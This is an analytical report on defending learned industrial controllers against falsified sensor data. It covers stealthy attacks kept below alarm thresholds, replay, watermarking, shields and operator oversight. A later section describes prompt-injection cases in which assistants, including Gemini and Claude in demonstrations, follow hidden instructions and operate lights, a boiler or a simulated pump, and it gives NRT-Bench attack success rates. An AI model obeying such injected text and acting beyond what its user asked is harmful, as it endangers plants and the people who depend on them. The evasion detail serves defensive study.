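After ten steps, the loose method can't rule out a deviation of almost 3 metres in a 4-metre tank, though the level can never be more than 5 cm off. How the correction depends on the level is easy to track for a linear controller, but a verification program can usually only approximate it for a neural network, so some of the overestimate remains and can build up. A useful proof about a day of operation is therefore much harder to get than a proof about one decision.

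### Filters, ensembles and detectors

A filter is meant to clean the input before it reaches the model, for example by averaging recent readings. Averaging suppresses errors that change quickly but not constant ones, and averaging over a long period also delays the controller's response to real changes.

An ensemble combines several models in the hope that one attack will not fool them all. One competition agent in the line-cutting study contained two agents and used whichever predicted the better result. An attacker trained on the competition's winner cut the winner's score from 48 to −82 and the two-part agent's from 3 to −65. The researchers suggest combining agents may have helped.

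However, an attacker trained directly on the two-part agent reduced the agent's score only to −51. This attacker should do at least as well as one trained on a different agent, because it could have learned the same attack. Its training therefore missed a stronger attack that was known to exist, and the −51 overstates the agent's robustness.

A detector of adversarial inputs is a second model, trained to recognise inputs altered to make the main model produce an error. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for a change that causes the error without triggering the detector.

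### When the attacker knows the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Suppose a designer rounds every tank reading to the nearest 10 cm to remove small false changes. A standard gradient attack fails completely, because a tiny change to the reading usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. The designer could honestly report that the attack never worked.

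An attacker who knows about the rounding ignores it when calculating the gradient, then waits until the level is near a rounding boundary. When the true level is 14.9 cm above the set point, a false change of 0.2 cm makes the controller receive 20 cm instead of 10 cm, so the rounding turns a 0.2 cm change into a 10 cm one.

Defences for image models repeatedly failed in much the same way. Tekeste and colleagues trace the contest between attackers and defenders back to spam filters in the 2000s, which senders could beat by adding words typical of ordinary mail. They describe defensive distillation as an early defence for neural networks. It trains a second network on the first one's outputs, which leaves very small gradients for an attacker to follow. Carlini and Wagner then defeated it with an attack that maximised a different quantity, whose gradient had not vanished. Athalye and colleagues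 later showed that a series of published defences had hidden the gradient without removing the weakness, and got past them with substitutes like the one in the rounding example. Adversarial training never made image models fully robust, but it held up much better, which is largely why it became the standard defence.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, found the same pattern in language models. Most of the published defences it examined had looked strong in their designers' own tests but failed against attacks adapted to each defence. The paper covers attempts to make chatbots and similar systems break their rules or obey instructions hidden in a text, and does not cover sensors or industrial controllers.

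Some research on power systems still uses weaker tests than the ones that misled the designers of image defences. *Learning a Generalized Model for Substation Level Voltage Estimation in Distribution Networks* (2025) added random noise and constant errors to at most 6% of a grid model's measurements, and describes the result as an upper bound on the model's resilience to attack. This is accurate because a deliberate attack can do at least as much harm, but an operator deciding whether to trust the model needs a lower bound.

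### Sensors are not images or chatbots

Defences may well last longer in a plant than on a public chatbot, where anyone can try thousands of prompts. An attacker's false readings must be physically consistent with each other, and each attempt on a working plant may set off an alarm. A defence that would fail against unlimited attempts on an image classifier might therefore still be worth having at a waterworks, though less so against an attacker who can practise on a copy of the model.

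An attacker may make larger changes than a model has been hardened against. Research on images mostly keeps ε, the limit on the size of a change, small enough that a person would not notice the change. People don't inspect raw sensor values that way, and an attacker who controls a sensor's messages can send any value that passes the plant's other checks. In the wind-farm simulation, the attacker could falsify the wind speed by more than half its true value. A certificate for errors of up to 3 megawatts does not cover an error of 50 megawatts, and an agent trained on voltage errors of 0.1 may fail at 0.2.

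Even perfect hardening would leave some of the damage. For the tank, lowering the gain from 1.8 to 0.5 cuts the worst deviation from 45 cm to 5 cm, and hardening can achieve that kind of improvement by removing excessive sensitivity. It can't remove the last 5 cm, because the controller has to follow its sensor to work, and one that ignored a false 1-metre drop in the water level would also ignore a real one.

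## Can the physics of the plant expose false readings?

Finding an error that hardening can't remove, such as the last 5 cm of error in the tank's level reading, requires information from outside the sensor. Flow meters, a second level sensor and the water's response to a deliberate disturbance can all help, because an attacker who falsifies one reading has to keep it consistent with the others. Engineers can also change the plant from time to time, or protect the messages that carry the readings.

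### Checking that the water adds up

When the town's pump delivers 20 cubic metres an hour and the town draws 10, the volume in the tank has to grow by 10 cubic metres an hour. If an attacker freezes the level reading, those 10 cubic metres are unaccounted for. An engineer can calculate

r = |rate of change of volume − inflow + outflow|

and set an alarm for when r exceeds a limit. This mass-balance rule needs no training data, so nobody can poison it, and it has no trained model whose quirks an attacker could exploit.

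The rule only tests whether the numbers agree, so an attacker who freezes the level reading can bring r back to zero by also reporting an outflow of 20 instead of 10. An attacker who can falsify only the level has to keep r below the limit, but that limit can't be very tight because real pumps and valves rarely deliver exactly their rated flow.

*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at 0.35 cubic metres an hour for a simulated SWaT tank, about 14% of its normal inflow. The same percentage in the town's tank would let an attacker hide an error that grows by 28 cm an hour. The rule also depends on the SWaT pump moving its rated 1.8 cubic metres an hour. A worn pump that moved 20% less would leave 0.36 cubic metres an hour unexplained, just enough to set off the alarm whenever it ran. The researchers did not test the rule on worn equipment.

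BALLAST uses the rule to protect a digital twin, here a neural network that forecasts the plant's state. The twin checks whether a planned change to the plant's computer network is safe. The attacker can poison up to 10% of the records used to retrain the twin, and succeeds if it then approves a change that takes the plant outside its alarm limits. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 78.5% to 12.1%.

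Two rules together produced this result. One raises an alarm when the twin agrees with the sensors but the amounts of water don't balance, which suggests that the twin has learned from false readings. The other raises an alarm when the amounts balance but the twin disagrees with the sensors, which suggests that the twin is wrong. The second alarm sounds only if the disagreement appears within an hour, because the researchers treat slower changes as ordinary wear. An attacker who poisoned the records over several months, like the one who gradually raised a monitor's threshold in an earlier example, could therefore avoid the second alarm.

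The percentages are also hard to interpret. The paper reports 100 trials for each type of attack, but 100 pass-or-fail trials can't give 78.5%. Each trial may have included several decisions, but the paper doesn't explain this.

More importantly, the attackers did not adapt to the defence. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues exclude an attacker who alters sensor readings and command records together so that the water balance still holds. They argue that this would require access to both the historian and the control logic. But their attacker can already alter historian records, and US agencies have described real scripts that change data inside PLCs. The 12.1% is therefore evidence only about attackers who don't know the rule or can't satisfy it.

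### How many false sensors can a plant tolerate?

A failed mass balance shows that some number is wrong, but not which one. More sensors can help. Suppose three sensors measure the level in the tank and the controller uses the middle reading. If the two uncompromised sensors report 2.00 and 2.01 metres, an attacker who controls the third cannot move the middle reading outside that range. But an attacker who controls two sensors can change the middle reading to 1 metre by making both report that value.

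Operators can be sure of recovering the true level only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors, and no better calculation can remove this limit. Suppose half the sensors read 2 metres and half read 1 metre. The level could be 2 metres with the second half falsified, or 1 metre with the first half falsified. The readings are identical in both cases, so any program must give the same answer in both and will be wrong in at least one.

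Sensors in a real plant measure different quantities, which are linked by the plant's physics and change over time. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how resilient linear systems of this kind are to corrupted sensors, and gave an efficient method for recovering the true state. They also proved that designing a controller to withstand such attacks reduces to designing an estimator that withstands them. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) also covers falsified commands, and derives the exact conditions under which the state can be recovered.

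When sensors measure different things, the limit can be far below half of them. It depends on s, the smallest number of readings that differ between any two possible states of the plant. An attacker who falsifies all s of these readings can make one state look exactly like the other. If the attacker falsifies only half of them, the data fit both states equally well, so the operator knows that something is wrong but can't correct it.

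In the three-bus grid with only its line meters, s is 2, so one false flow set off the alarm but the estimator could not identify the faulty meter. Liu, Ning and Reiter found four-meter attacks on all of their test grids, including one with 1,122 meters. Falsifying two well-chosen meters would therefore prevent a reliable correction on these grids.

Extra sensors cost money, and they help only if an attacker can't falsify all the readings at once. Three level sensors that share one network link give no more protection than one against an attacker on that link. Separate wiring and different measuring principles make it harder to falsify the sensors together.

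### A secret signal in the pump

A recording of normal operation, like the one Stuxnet replayed at Natanz, can pass both kinds of check if it covers all the sensors, because the recorded readings were consistent with each other. But it can't contain the plant's response to what is happening now. A controller can exploit this by adding a small secret random change, called a watermark, to its commands and checking whether the readings show its effect.

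Take the tank with a gain of 0.5 and an accurate sensor. At each step the controller now orders a correction of −0.5x(t) + e(t), where e(t) is the watermark. If ordinary disturbances w(t) also move the level by about 1 cm per step, then

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + e(t) + w(t).

The controller has the value of the watermark e(t), so it can predict the next level as 0.5x(t) + e(t), leaving a residual of w(t). If an attacker replays old readings, those readings contain an old watermark e′(t) instead, and the residual becomes w(t) + e′(t) − e(t), which is larger on average.

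| Typical size of watermark | Typical deviation of the real level, no attack | Average squared residual during a replay | Readings needed to detect a replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 cm | 1.0 | Undetectable |
| 0.5 cm | 1.29 cm | 1.5 | About 220 |
| 1 cm | 1.63 cm | 3.0 | About 28 |

The last column is for a check that catches nine replays in ten and raises a false alarm in one test per thousand. The larger watermark detects a replay about eight times faster, but it constantly makes the level vary about 40% more than it would without a watermark. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) treats the choice as an optimisation problem and gives a procedure that approaches the best signal over time, even if the engineer doesn't know the system's parameters. Its evidence comes from numerical examples. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019)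 measures the loss of control performance with the standard quadratic penalty from control theory, which counts large deviations more heavily than small ones.

Adding a watermark to a conventional controller can be fairly simple because, in the standard linear theory, the best gain does not depend on the size of the watermark signal, as *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) notes. A learned controller has no such guarantee and might amplify the signal if its response is steep in some states.

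A watermark does not expose every false reading. If an attacker adds 5 cm to each live reading, the readings still rise and fall with the secret signal, so the residual stays the same. Only the start of the offset could reveal it, and the attacker can introduce the offset slowly. An attacker who can read the commands and has a good model of the tank can also calculate how the level should respond to the signal and include that response in the false readings. Stuxnet controlled the PLCs, so its creators might have been able to do this too.

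### Changing the grid to expose old attacks

False data of the form Hc pass a grid's residual check only if the attacker has the right H. A moving target defence changes the system from time to time so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Power electronics installed on a power line can change its susceptance, and therefore H.

In the three-bus grid, suppose the operator raises the susceptance of line 1–2 from 10 to 12. The consistency check for the three flows becomes

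(10/12) × flow 1–2 + flow 2–3 − flow 1–3 = 0.

The attacker still uses the old values, subtracting 0.1 from the reading for line 1–2 and adding 0.1 to the reading for line 2–3. The check now gives −0.083 + 0.1, a mismatch of about 0.017. But if each meter is typically wrong by 0.01, ordinary errors produce a mismatch of about 0.016 without an attack. An alarm set at three times that level would catch the attack in only about one set of readings in 40. Averaging many readings would help by reducing random errors, but it would not remove constant calibration errors.

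The change also does nothing against an attack that avoids the altered line. If the attacker shifts the angle at bus 3 instead, only the readings for lines 1–3 and 2–3 change. Those lines still have susceptances of 10, so the false data remain perfectly consistent.

A larger change would expose the old attack more clearly, but it would also redirect more power. Raising the susceptance to 12 increases the real flow on line 1–2, already above its limit of 0.95, from 1.0 to 1.06. Lowering it to 8 would reduce the flow to 0.92 and leave a larger mismatch of 0.025, so here the operator could make the line safer and the attack easier to detect. Under other grid conditions, the same change might overload a different line.

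In their August 2026 survey of existing research, Zografopoulos and colleagues recommend moving target defences against attackers who have time to study a fixed model. They did not test the defences themselves. They describe a design that changes the grid's electrical properties and takes a majority vote among several different learned detectors. Combining the two methods requires fewer detectors and smaller changes to the lines, which lowers the cost. They also say that a change makes the attacker's old knowledge invalid, but the three-bus example suggests that slightly outdated knowledge can still be good enough.

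### Shuffling sensor labels

Haider and colleagues change the labels on the sensor readings rather than changing the grid itself. Their system, ROAM, uses phasor measurement units, which record voltages and currents with precise time stamps. A data concentrator collects the readings, shuffles the sensor labels that a reinforcement-learning agent selects, and sends everything to the control centre. The control centre restores the labels with a shared secret or by matching the readings to a forecast. An attacker on the link between the concentrator and the control centre who tries to falsify one sensor's reading will probably alter another's, and the result is less likely to fit the grid's equations.

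The researchers tested ROAM in simulation on 500 prepared attacks it had not been trained on, and then against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

| Grid | False values on target and undetected, prepared → trained attacker | Error at the targeted sensors, prepared → trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 2.2% → 2.6% | 15% → 38% |
| 57 buses | 2.9% → 1.8% | 32% → 58% |
| 118 buses | 1.7% → 1.1% | 5% → 21% |

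The low percentages in the middle column are ROAM's main result, but they leave out false values that land on the wrong sensor, which the paper counts as exposed even if nothing detects them. About 7% of the falsified sensors escaped detection, and the last column shows that the control centre could still have badly wrong data.

The improvement is also smaller than it looks. Without shuffling, only 31% of false values went undetected on the 14-bus grid, although the attacks were supposed to pass the ordinary check for bad data. An exact attack of the form Hc would have passed every time.

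The trained attacker had data on how much shuffling the defender was doing, but not on which labels had changed. On the two larger grids, it got a smaller share of its false values to their targets undetected than the prepared attacks did, but it caused larger errors. Its reward gave more weight to causing errors than to avoiding detection, so these results don't show how well a more cautious attacker would do.

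If an attacker steals the shared secret, shuffling can make false values harder to detect. When a version that relied only on the secret shuffled a fifth of the labels, an attacker who had the secret got 46% of false values through undetected, compared with 31% without shuffling. Restoring some labels from forecasts should limit this damage, but the researchers have not yet tested the combined method against a stolen secret.

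ROAM's detection rate reached 83% by the end of a session on a real-time simulator of the 118-bus grid, with 18 virtual measurement units and one physical one, compared with 93% in ordinary simulation. ROAM shuffled the labels every 3 seconds, and the new labels took 78 milliseconds on average to take effect, and 383 at worst.

ROAM also assumes that readings are genuine when they reach the concentrator. If an attacker falsifies one before then, shuffling gives no protection, because the control centre restores the label and puts the false value where the attacker wanted it. The paper lists the link between sensor and concentrator as a possible point of attack, but the design seems to protect only the link from the concentrator onward.

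### Moving the controllers' addresses

BALLAST changes network addresses to stop an intruder from finding the PLCs. In a simulation with seven devices, 99.5% of an intruder's probes reached a device when the addresses were fixed, compared with 14.8% with BALLAST. The time to find all the devices rose from 12 seconds to about 5 minutes. This makes an attack harder to prepare, but it doesn't expose a false reading. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues point out that someone who already has a PLC's real address can still operate its valve.

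Changing addresses can also disturb the plant, because messages get lost or arrive late while a valve is moving. Random changes pushed the simulated plant outside its alarm limits 18 times in 50 half-hour runs, and an earlier learned method did so 5 times. BALLAST had no violations, because its digital twin blocks changes that look unsafe. But with only 50 runs, its true violation rate could be as high as 5.8% per run, and its improvement over the earlier learned method falls just short of statistical significance.

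These results come from an emulated network connected to a simulator based on SWaT, although the abstract describes them as results on the SWaT test bed. The tests used no physical PLC or industrial switch. The researchers warn that some commercial switches would update their rules too slowly for the current design, and say they are working with water utilities on hardware tests.

### Messages that prove who sent them

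ROAM needs an encrypted and authenticated link to share its secret, and a similar link could carry the readings. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each reading and a counter, and the receiver repeats the calculation. The codes won't match if someone has changed the reading, and the counter will be out of date if someone has replayed an old message. This would expose practically any change an attacker made on the protected link, whereas ROAM missed about 7% of falsified sensors. Haider and colleagues don't compare the two approaches, but an advantage of theirs is that it works with the existing message format.

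Authentication is often difficult in older plants because field devices lack the computing power for it, and someone has to issue and replace the keys. Newer equipment has more options. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a method that identifies a battery by physical characteristics that are hard to copy. They also cite digital signatures that should resist future quantum computers and are fast enough for the messages that protect substations.

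Authentication can't expose a reading that was already false when the device signed it. A thermometer with warm air blowing on it will send a wrong temperature with a valid authentication code, and a tampered car radio can sign a false position. Zografopoulos and colleagues make the same point about a field device whose software an attacker has altered.

Phasor measurement units have a less obvious version of this weakness, because many get the time from satellites. On a 50 Hz grid, a clock error of 32 microseconds changes the measured voltage angle by 0.01 radians, the same shift as in the attack on bus 2. Zografopoulos and colleagues report that researchers have reproduced the effect of false satellite timing in real-time hardware tests. The unit would put a valid signature on the wrong angle, so authentication would not expose the error. The control centre could still detect it with a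 residual check, because the line meter readings would match the true angle.

### How much damage stays below the alarm?

All the checks on physical readings allow some disagreement, and an attacker can do harm while staying within that limit. A detection rate doesn't show how much harm is possible. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposed measuring the worst damage an attacker can do without raising an alarm, and plotting it against the average time between false alarms. If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the better one permits less hidden damage.

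The tank's monitor in the water plant section makes one prediction a minute. Suppose ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 0.125 cm, and an attacker who knows the threshold keeps every error just below it, always in the same direction.

| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms | Hidden error after one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 cm | 22 minutes | 15 cm |
| 0.375 cm | 6 hours | 22.5 cm |
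| 0.5 cm | 11 days | 30 cm |

The first setting permits the least damage, but it raises a false alarm every 22 minutes, which no operator would accept. All three settings might detect every attack in a test that used only large, sudden ones.

Urbina and colleagues compare stateless detectors, which judge each reading separately, with stateful ones, which take past errors into account. A stateful version of the tank's monitor could keep a running total of errors in each direction, subtract 0.1 cm from each total every minute without letting it fall below zero, and raise an alarm when either total reaches 0.7 cm. False alarms would be about as rare as in the last row of the table, but the attacker could hide an error of only 6.7 cm in the first hour, which is the 0.7 cm allowed in the total plus the 0.1 cm subtracted in each of the 60 minutes.

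This does not stop a patient attacker. The tank's walls rise a metre above the level at which the pump stops, so the tank overflows once the hidden error reaches 100 cm. That takes a little over 3 hours with the stateless monitor and about 16.5 hours with the stateful one. The extra time is useful if someone checks the level with an independent instrument every shift.

Neither ROAM nor BALLAST provides the figures needed for such a comparison. ROAM reports no false-alarm rate. BALLAST reports one, but it counts legitimate network traffic mistaken for an intruder's probes, not false alarms from the mass-balance rule. Simply tightening that rule's limit might lower the 12.1%, and the published results wouldn't show how many more false alarms the operators would get.

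## Do fallback controllers and operators contain the damage?

When a false reading gets past every check, the plant can still limit what the learned controller does with it. A simpler program can take over before the tank overflows, and a separate safety system and an operator with an off switch may back it up. These fallbacks can work without recognising the attack, but each needs at least one piece of information the attacker hasn't falsified.

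### A simpler controller in reserve

Engineers can prove much more about a few lines of logic than about a neural network. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, takes advantage of this by combining the two. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it has a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which one runs the plant. *S3A* (2012) lists pacemakers and avionics among the architecture's uses.

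The monitor has to act before the plant reaches its limit. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a state is "recoverable" if the safe controller can keep the plant within its limits from that state onward. The monitor lets the learned controller continue for one more time step only if the plant would still be recoverable afterwards, even with the state changing at its maximum rate.

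Suppose the water in the town's 4-metre tank must stay below 3.8 metres. The learned controller decides every 6 minutes whether the pump should run. The safe controller simply turns the pump off, but the pump takes 3 minutes to run down. In the worst case the town draws nothing and the level rises by 2 metres an hour, which is 20 cm in 6 minutes and at most 10 cm during the run-down. The switching rule is therefore

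turn the pump off if level + 20 cm + 10 cm > 380 cm,

or whenever the level is above 3.5 metres. At 3.49 metres the learned controller may continue. The level can then reach 3.69 metres before the next check and 3.79 metres before the pump stops.

This caution means the town loses most of the use of the top 30 cm below the limit, which holds 18 minutes of normal demand. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) also describes filters that adjust the learned controller's action gradually instead of switching. Such a filter could slow a variable-speed pump as the level rises, which would leave less of the tank unused.

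### When the monitor reads the false sensor

If the level reading is 50 cm too low, the monitor turns the pump off at a true level of 4 metres, when the tank is already full. If the attacker freezes the reading at 2 metres, the monitor never turns the pump off. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of resilience methods, lists sensor spoofing among the problems the design does not address.

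An attacker can also use the safe controller to cause harm. If the attacker freezes the reading at 3.6 metres, the pump stays off, and a tank with 3 metres of water runs dry in three hours. Turning the pump off prevents an overflow, but it is not a safe state because the town can lose its water supply.

A float switch at 3.7 metres, wired directly to the pump's power supply, would stop the overflow whatever the level sensor reported. The water would rise at most another 10 cm as the pump ran down, to 3.8 metres. An attacker on the network couldn't change the height of the float. A second float near the bottom could sound an alarm before the tank ran dry. But the floats wouldn't limit harm that leaves the level normal, such as wasted electricity, worn valves or too much chlorine.

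### Blocking single actions

A shield is a program that prevents a reinforcement-learning agent from taking unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes one kind that gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, and another that replaces the agent's choice only when it is unsafe.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate their shield with a 100-litre hot water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, users draw up to 1 litre a second, and the valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Up to 6 litres can enter in that time, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A computer derives this rule by treating control as a game against an opponent who always makes the worst move that the description of the tank allows. They prove that the shield prevents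 every violation if the description is correct, and that it blocks only actions that could lead to one.

The proof depends on the reported level. If the sensor reads 5 litres low, the shield allows the valve to open when the tank holds 98 litres, and the tank may overflow. A frozen reading would be consistent with the description of the tank, because an inflow and an outflow of 1 litre a second would keep the level constant.

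*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a shield that simulates each switching action before allowing it. After a forced line outage on a 14-bus grid, a learned agent kept the grid running for an average of 50 of 200 time steps without the shield and 158 with it. Even with the shield, the average peak line load was 114% of the limit. After an outage, doing nothing can also cause an overload, so the shield may have had no safe action available.

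A shield that blocks bad actions also doesn't make up for an agent that chooses poorly. Without outages, an agent that picked random actions behind a shield lasted 102 steps, compared with 164 for a learned agent with no shield. These figures need an independent check, because the paper is visibly an unfinished draft and describes its experiments inconsistently. It also tested agents only with true readings, not manipulated ones.

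### Fallbacks tested with false readings

A fallback can work during an attack if something other than the false readings triggers it. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) tested this on a robot working near a human arm. The attacker replayed old observations that showed the robot moving away from the arm while it was actually moving closer. A monitor that judged distance from those observations would not have triggered a stop.

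The researchers instead detected the replay with a watermark, like the secret signal in the pump commands described earlier. The robot stopped when the estimated probability of an attack stayed above 0.9 for a set time. It came within 3 cm of the arm in 20 of 30 runs without this fallback and in none with it. Two of the 30 stops came before the attack had begun, so false alarms will sometimes interrupt normal work. Such interruptions matter little for a robot arm but more for a pump that supplies a town. As in the earlier pump example, a constant error added to live readings might go undetected.

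*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) takes a more cautious approach and tests it on a drone. The filter works out every state that is plausible given the readings and the chance that some sensors are false, and it allows only actions that are safe in all of those states. Suppose two sensors on the town's tank report 3.0 and 3.6 metres, and at most one is false. The filter has to account for a possible level of 3.6 metres, so it stops the pump. This prevents an overflow, but an attacker who controls one sensor can stop the pump whenever they like.

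### Safety instrumented systems and Triton

Many large process plants have a separate safety instrumented system, which warns staff or stops the process when a reading passes a safety limit. The strictest form has its own sensors, controller and shut-off valves. Like the float switch, but on a larger scale, it works without identifying why the process has become dangerous.

According to *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025), plants increasingly run control and safety systems on shared platforms instead of fully separating them, because shared platforms cost less and make it easier to exchange data. An attacker who gets into the control network may then be able to reach the safety system too.

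In 2017, attackers broke into the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They then installed malware, now known as Triton, that could change how those controllers worked. *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2021) attributes their access partly to a misconfigured firewall, antivirus alarms that staff overlooked, and a physical key on the controllers that someone had left in the programming position.

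The malware was incomplete and accidentally made the controllers shut the plant down. *Consumer, Commercial and Industrial IoT (In)Security* (2021) describes this as a minor disruption that led operators to investigate. Without this mistake, the plant might have kept running with a safety system that no longer protected it.

Triton did not involve a learned model, but it shows that attackers can reach a plant's safety system. If an attacker disables that system first, a false reading that would have caused only a shutdown could cause an explosion. A float switch without software is much harder to disable remotely.

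### How long does an operator have?

Official guidance often asks for a person to oversee the model, but an operator can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm.

When an attacker freezes the tank's level reading at 2 metres, the tank overflows two hours later. Operators could turn off the pump in a minute, but the display shows a steady 2 metres throughout, so they have no reason to check. If staff inspect the tank once every eight hours, there is about a one-in-four chance that an inspection falls within those two hours.

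Faster processes leave operators no time to intervene. A car at 60 km/h covers the last 20 metres to a hidden pedestrian in 1.2 seconds. Swissgrid's operators check the autopilot's purchases only afterwards, so they can limit how long an attack lasts but can't prevent the first loss.

Alarms can also take up the operator's time. At one record a second, the best monitor in the FEVA-ICS tests would flag more than 1,300 normal records an hour under attack, up from about 18. Even if software combined every 100 flags into one alarm, checking an hour's alarms at five minutes each would take more than an hour.

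False alarms give operators a reason to stop trusting even a good monitor. If it raises a false alarm every 11 days and the plant suffers one real attack in ten years, an operator who dismissed every alarm would be right more than 99% of the time.

Operators can trust a controller too little, as they did at first at Swissgrid, or too much, which is a risk at the Yokkaichi chemical plant now that staff are used to surprising valve movements. Both examples are anecdotes, and neither involved an attack. Most of the attack experiments described so far did not include an operator, so they can't show how often a real operator would notice a false display or overrule a model that had been right for years.

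### When the adviser reads the attacker's text

*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) proposes language models as assistants for grid operators, partly because operators must handle complicated faults quickly. An assistant could read hundreds of alarms, logs and maintenance messages and suggest what to do, but an attacker may be able to write some of that text.

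Prompt injection means getting a language model to follow an attacker's instructions. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the indirect form, in which the attacker puts the instructions in something the model will read while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. Language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. The attacker needs only a way to get a few sentences into the model's input, not a copy of the model or any mathematics.

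The clearest demonstration with physical effects took place in a home. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) showed that an attacker could manipulate Google's Gemini assistants by sending an email or a calendar invitation. Android Authority (2025) reports that the researchers used one invitation to control lights, windows and a boiler, and that Google says it has fixed the specific flaws. This is good evidence that injected text can control physical equipment through a commercial product, but a home has few of the interlocks found in an industrial plant.

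The industrial evidence is weaker. In *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, the pseudonymous blogger veganmosfet (2025) connected the Claude assistant to a mock-up of a Siemens SCADA system. When asked to summarise a document containing hidden instructions, Claude also sent a command to switch on a pump. The pump was simulated, and the damaged machines in the post are fictional. So is the engineer who had grown tired of confirming commands and set the software to accept them all. In a later post, veganmosfet (2025) attacked a home-made agent through a web page and reported that every model tested failed.

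The leading commercial models now resist most direct forms of injection, according to *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which studied assistants that read security logs. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested instructions of the kind an attacker could print on a sign or label. Its success rates are an upper bound, because the researchers gave the text directly to the model instead of having a camera read it.

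### A simulated nuclear control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests in an industrial setting. It simulated a nuclear control room in which one language model played all five operators. An attacker sent up to ten messages per session, posing, for example, as a manager, a regulator or a supplier. An attack counted as successful if the simulated plant lost any of six critical safety functions.

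Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against four models, and between 8.7% and 12.1% succeeded. When the attacker instead wrote new messages in response to each model, 23.7% succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude had the lowest rate in the replay, so the recorded attacks were a poor guide to how it would handle an attacker who adapts, though the two sets of attacks also differ in other ways.

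Of the 149 attacks, 50 beat at least one of the four models and none beat all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have almost entirely different weaknesses, but chance would give nearly the same result. If each model failed at random at its own rate, about 55 attacks would beat at least one model and almost certainly none would beat all four. A panel of models in which any member can veto an action might still help, but the researchers didn't test one.

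They also added ten guardrails, such as requiring two operators to approve major actions, and a safety adviser played by the same language model. The table shows how many of 72 attacks succeeded with all the guardrails on and the plant starting in normal operation.

| Model | Without the adviser | With the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 31 |

The adviser clearly helped GPT-5.4 mini. The increase for Claude is small enough to be chance, so the claim that a defence can make a model less safe needs more tests. It is much clearer that the same defence can help one model far more than another, so an operator who changes the model would have to test the defences again.

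The simulator was simplified and text-based, and a program with fixed rules replaced the human who approves major actions. All four models were also small compared with the leading ones, so the percentages are not estimates for a real control room.

### Checking the command instead of the text

*NetInjectBench* (2026), a study of agents that manage computer networks, recommends treating a model's output as a proposal and making an independent check the final safety barrier. Rafy (2026) built such a check for a power grid in *TwinGridShield*. Before releasing a command, the check calculates the resulting power flows and rejects any command that would overload a line or cut off part of the grid.

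Rafy tested it on a 14-bus grid with a program that proposed unsafe commands at a preset rate, so the results don't show how easily an attacker could mislead a real language model. Of 421 unsafe commands, a filter that searched for suspicious phrases let through 210, and the power-flow check let through none. Rafy points out that the power-flow result shows only that the software works as designed, because the same calculation had decided which commands counted as unsafe.

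In the tests with errors, the check accepted 5.6% of unsafe commands when the load readings were wrong by up to 20%, and 30.1% when the lines could carry 20% less than the check assumed. The errors in the load readings were random and partly cancelled out, whereas an attacker would choose errors that add up. False data of the form Hc could make an overloaded line appear to have spare capacity, and the check would then approve commands based on that false capacity.

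An assistant that only gives advice sends no commands that a safeguard could check. If injected text makes it describe a rising water level as a known sensor fault, the operator may dismiss a real alarm. The float switch at 3.7 metres would still stop the pump.

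## How should a system be tested, and what do the rules require?

To find out what a determined attacker could still do, the operator has to attack a copy of the complete system and see whether the plant would come to harm. A single float switch is easy to check, but a plant's defences act together, so a list of them isn't enough. Few rules require such a test yet, and the European Union has postponed the most demanding rule until December 2027.

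### Describing the attack first

Before running anything, the tester should write down what the attacker can reach, which physical loss the plant must avoid and how far the attacker can change each reading. For the town's tank, the description might be:

| Item | Choice for the tank |
|---|---|
| Loss to prevent | The tank overflows or runs dry |
| Access | The attacker can read and change level messages on their way to the PLC, but cannot touch the flow meters, pump commands or floats |
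| Knowledge | A full copy of the controller and the monitor |
| Limit | Up to 50 cm in either direction |
| Time | 24 hours, starting whenever the attacker chooses |
| End of a trial | A loss, an alarm that staff would act on, or the end of the 24 hours |

Naming a physical loss stops the tester from counting harmless errors. If a false reading makes the pump start ten minutes early, the model's output is wrong but nobody loses water. Naming the loss also makes the tester look for harm that the model's own score leaves out, as with the simulated drone whose reward rose while it violated more safety limits.

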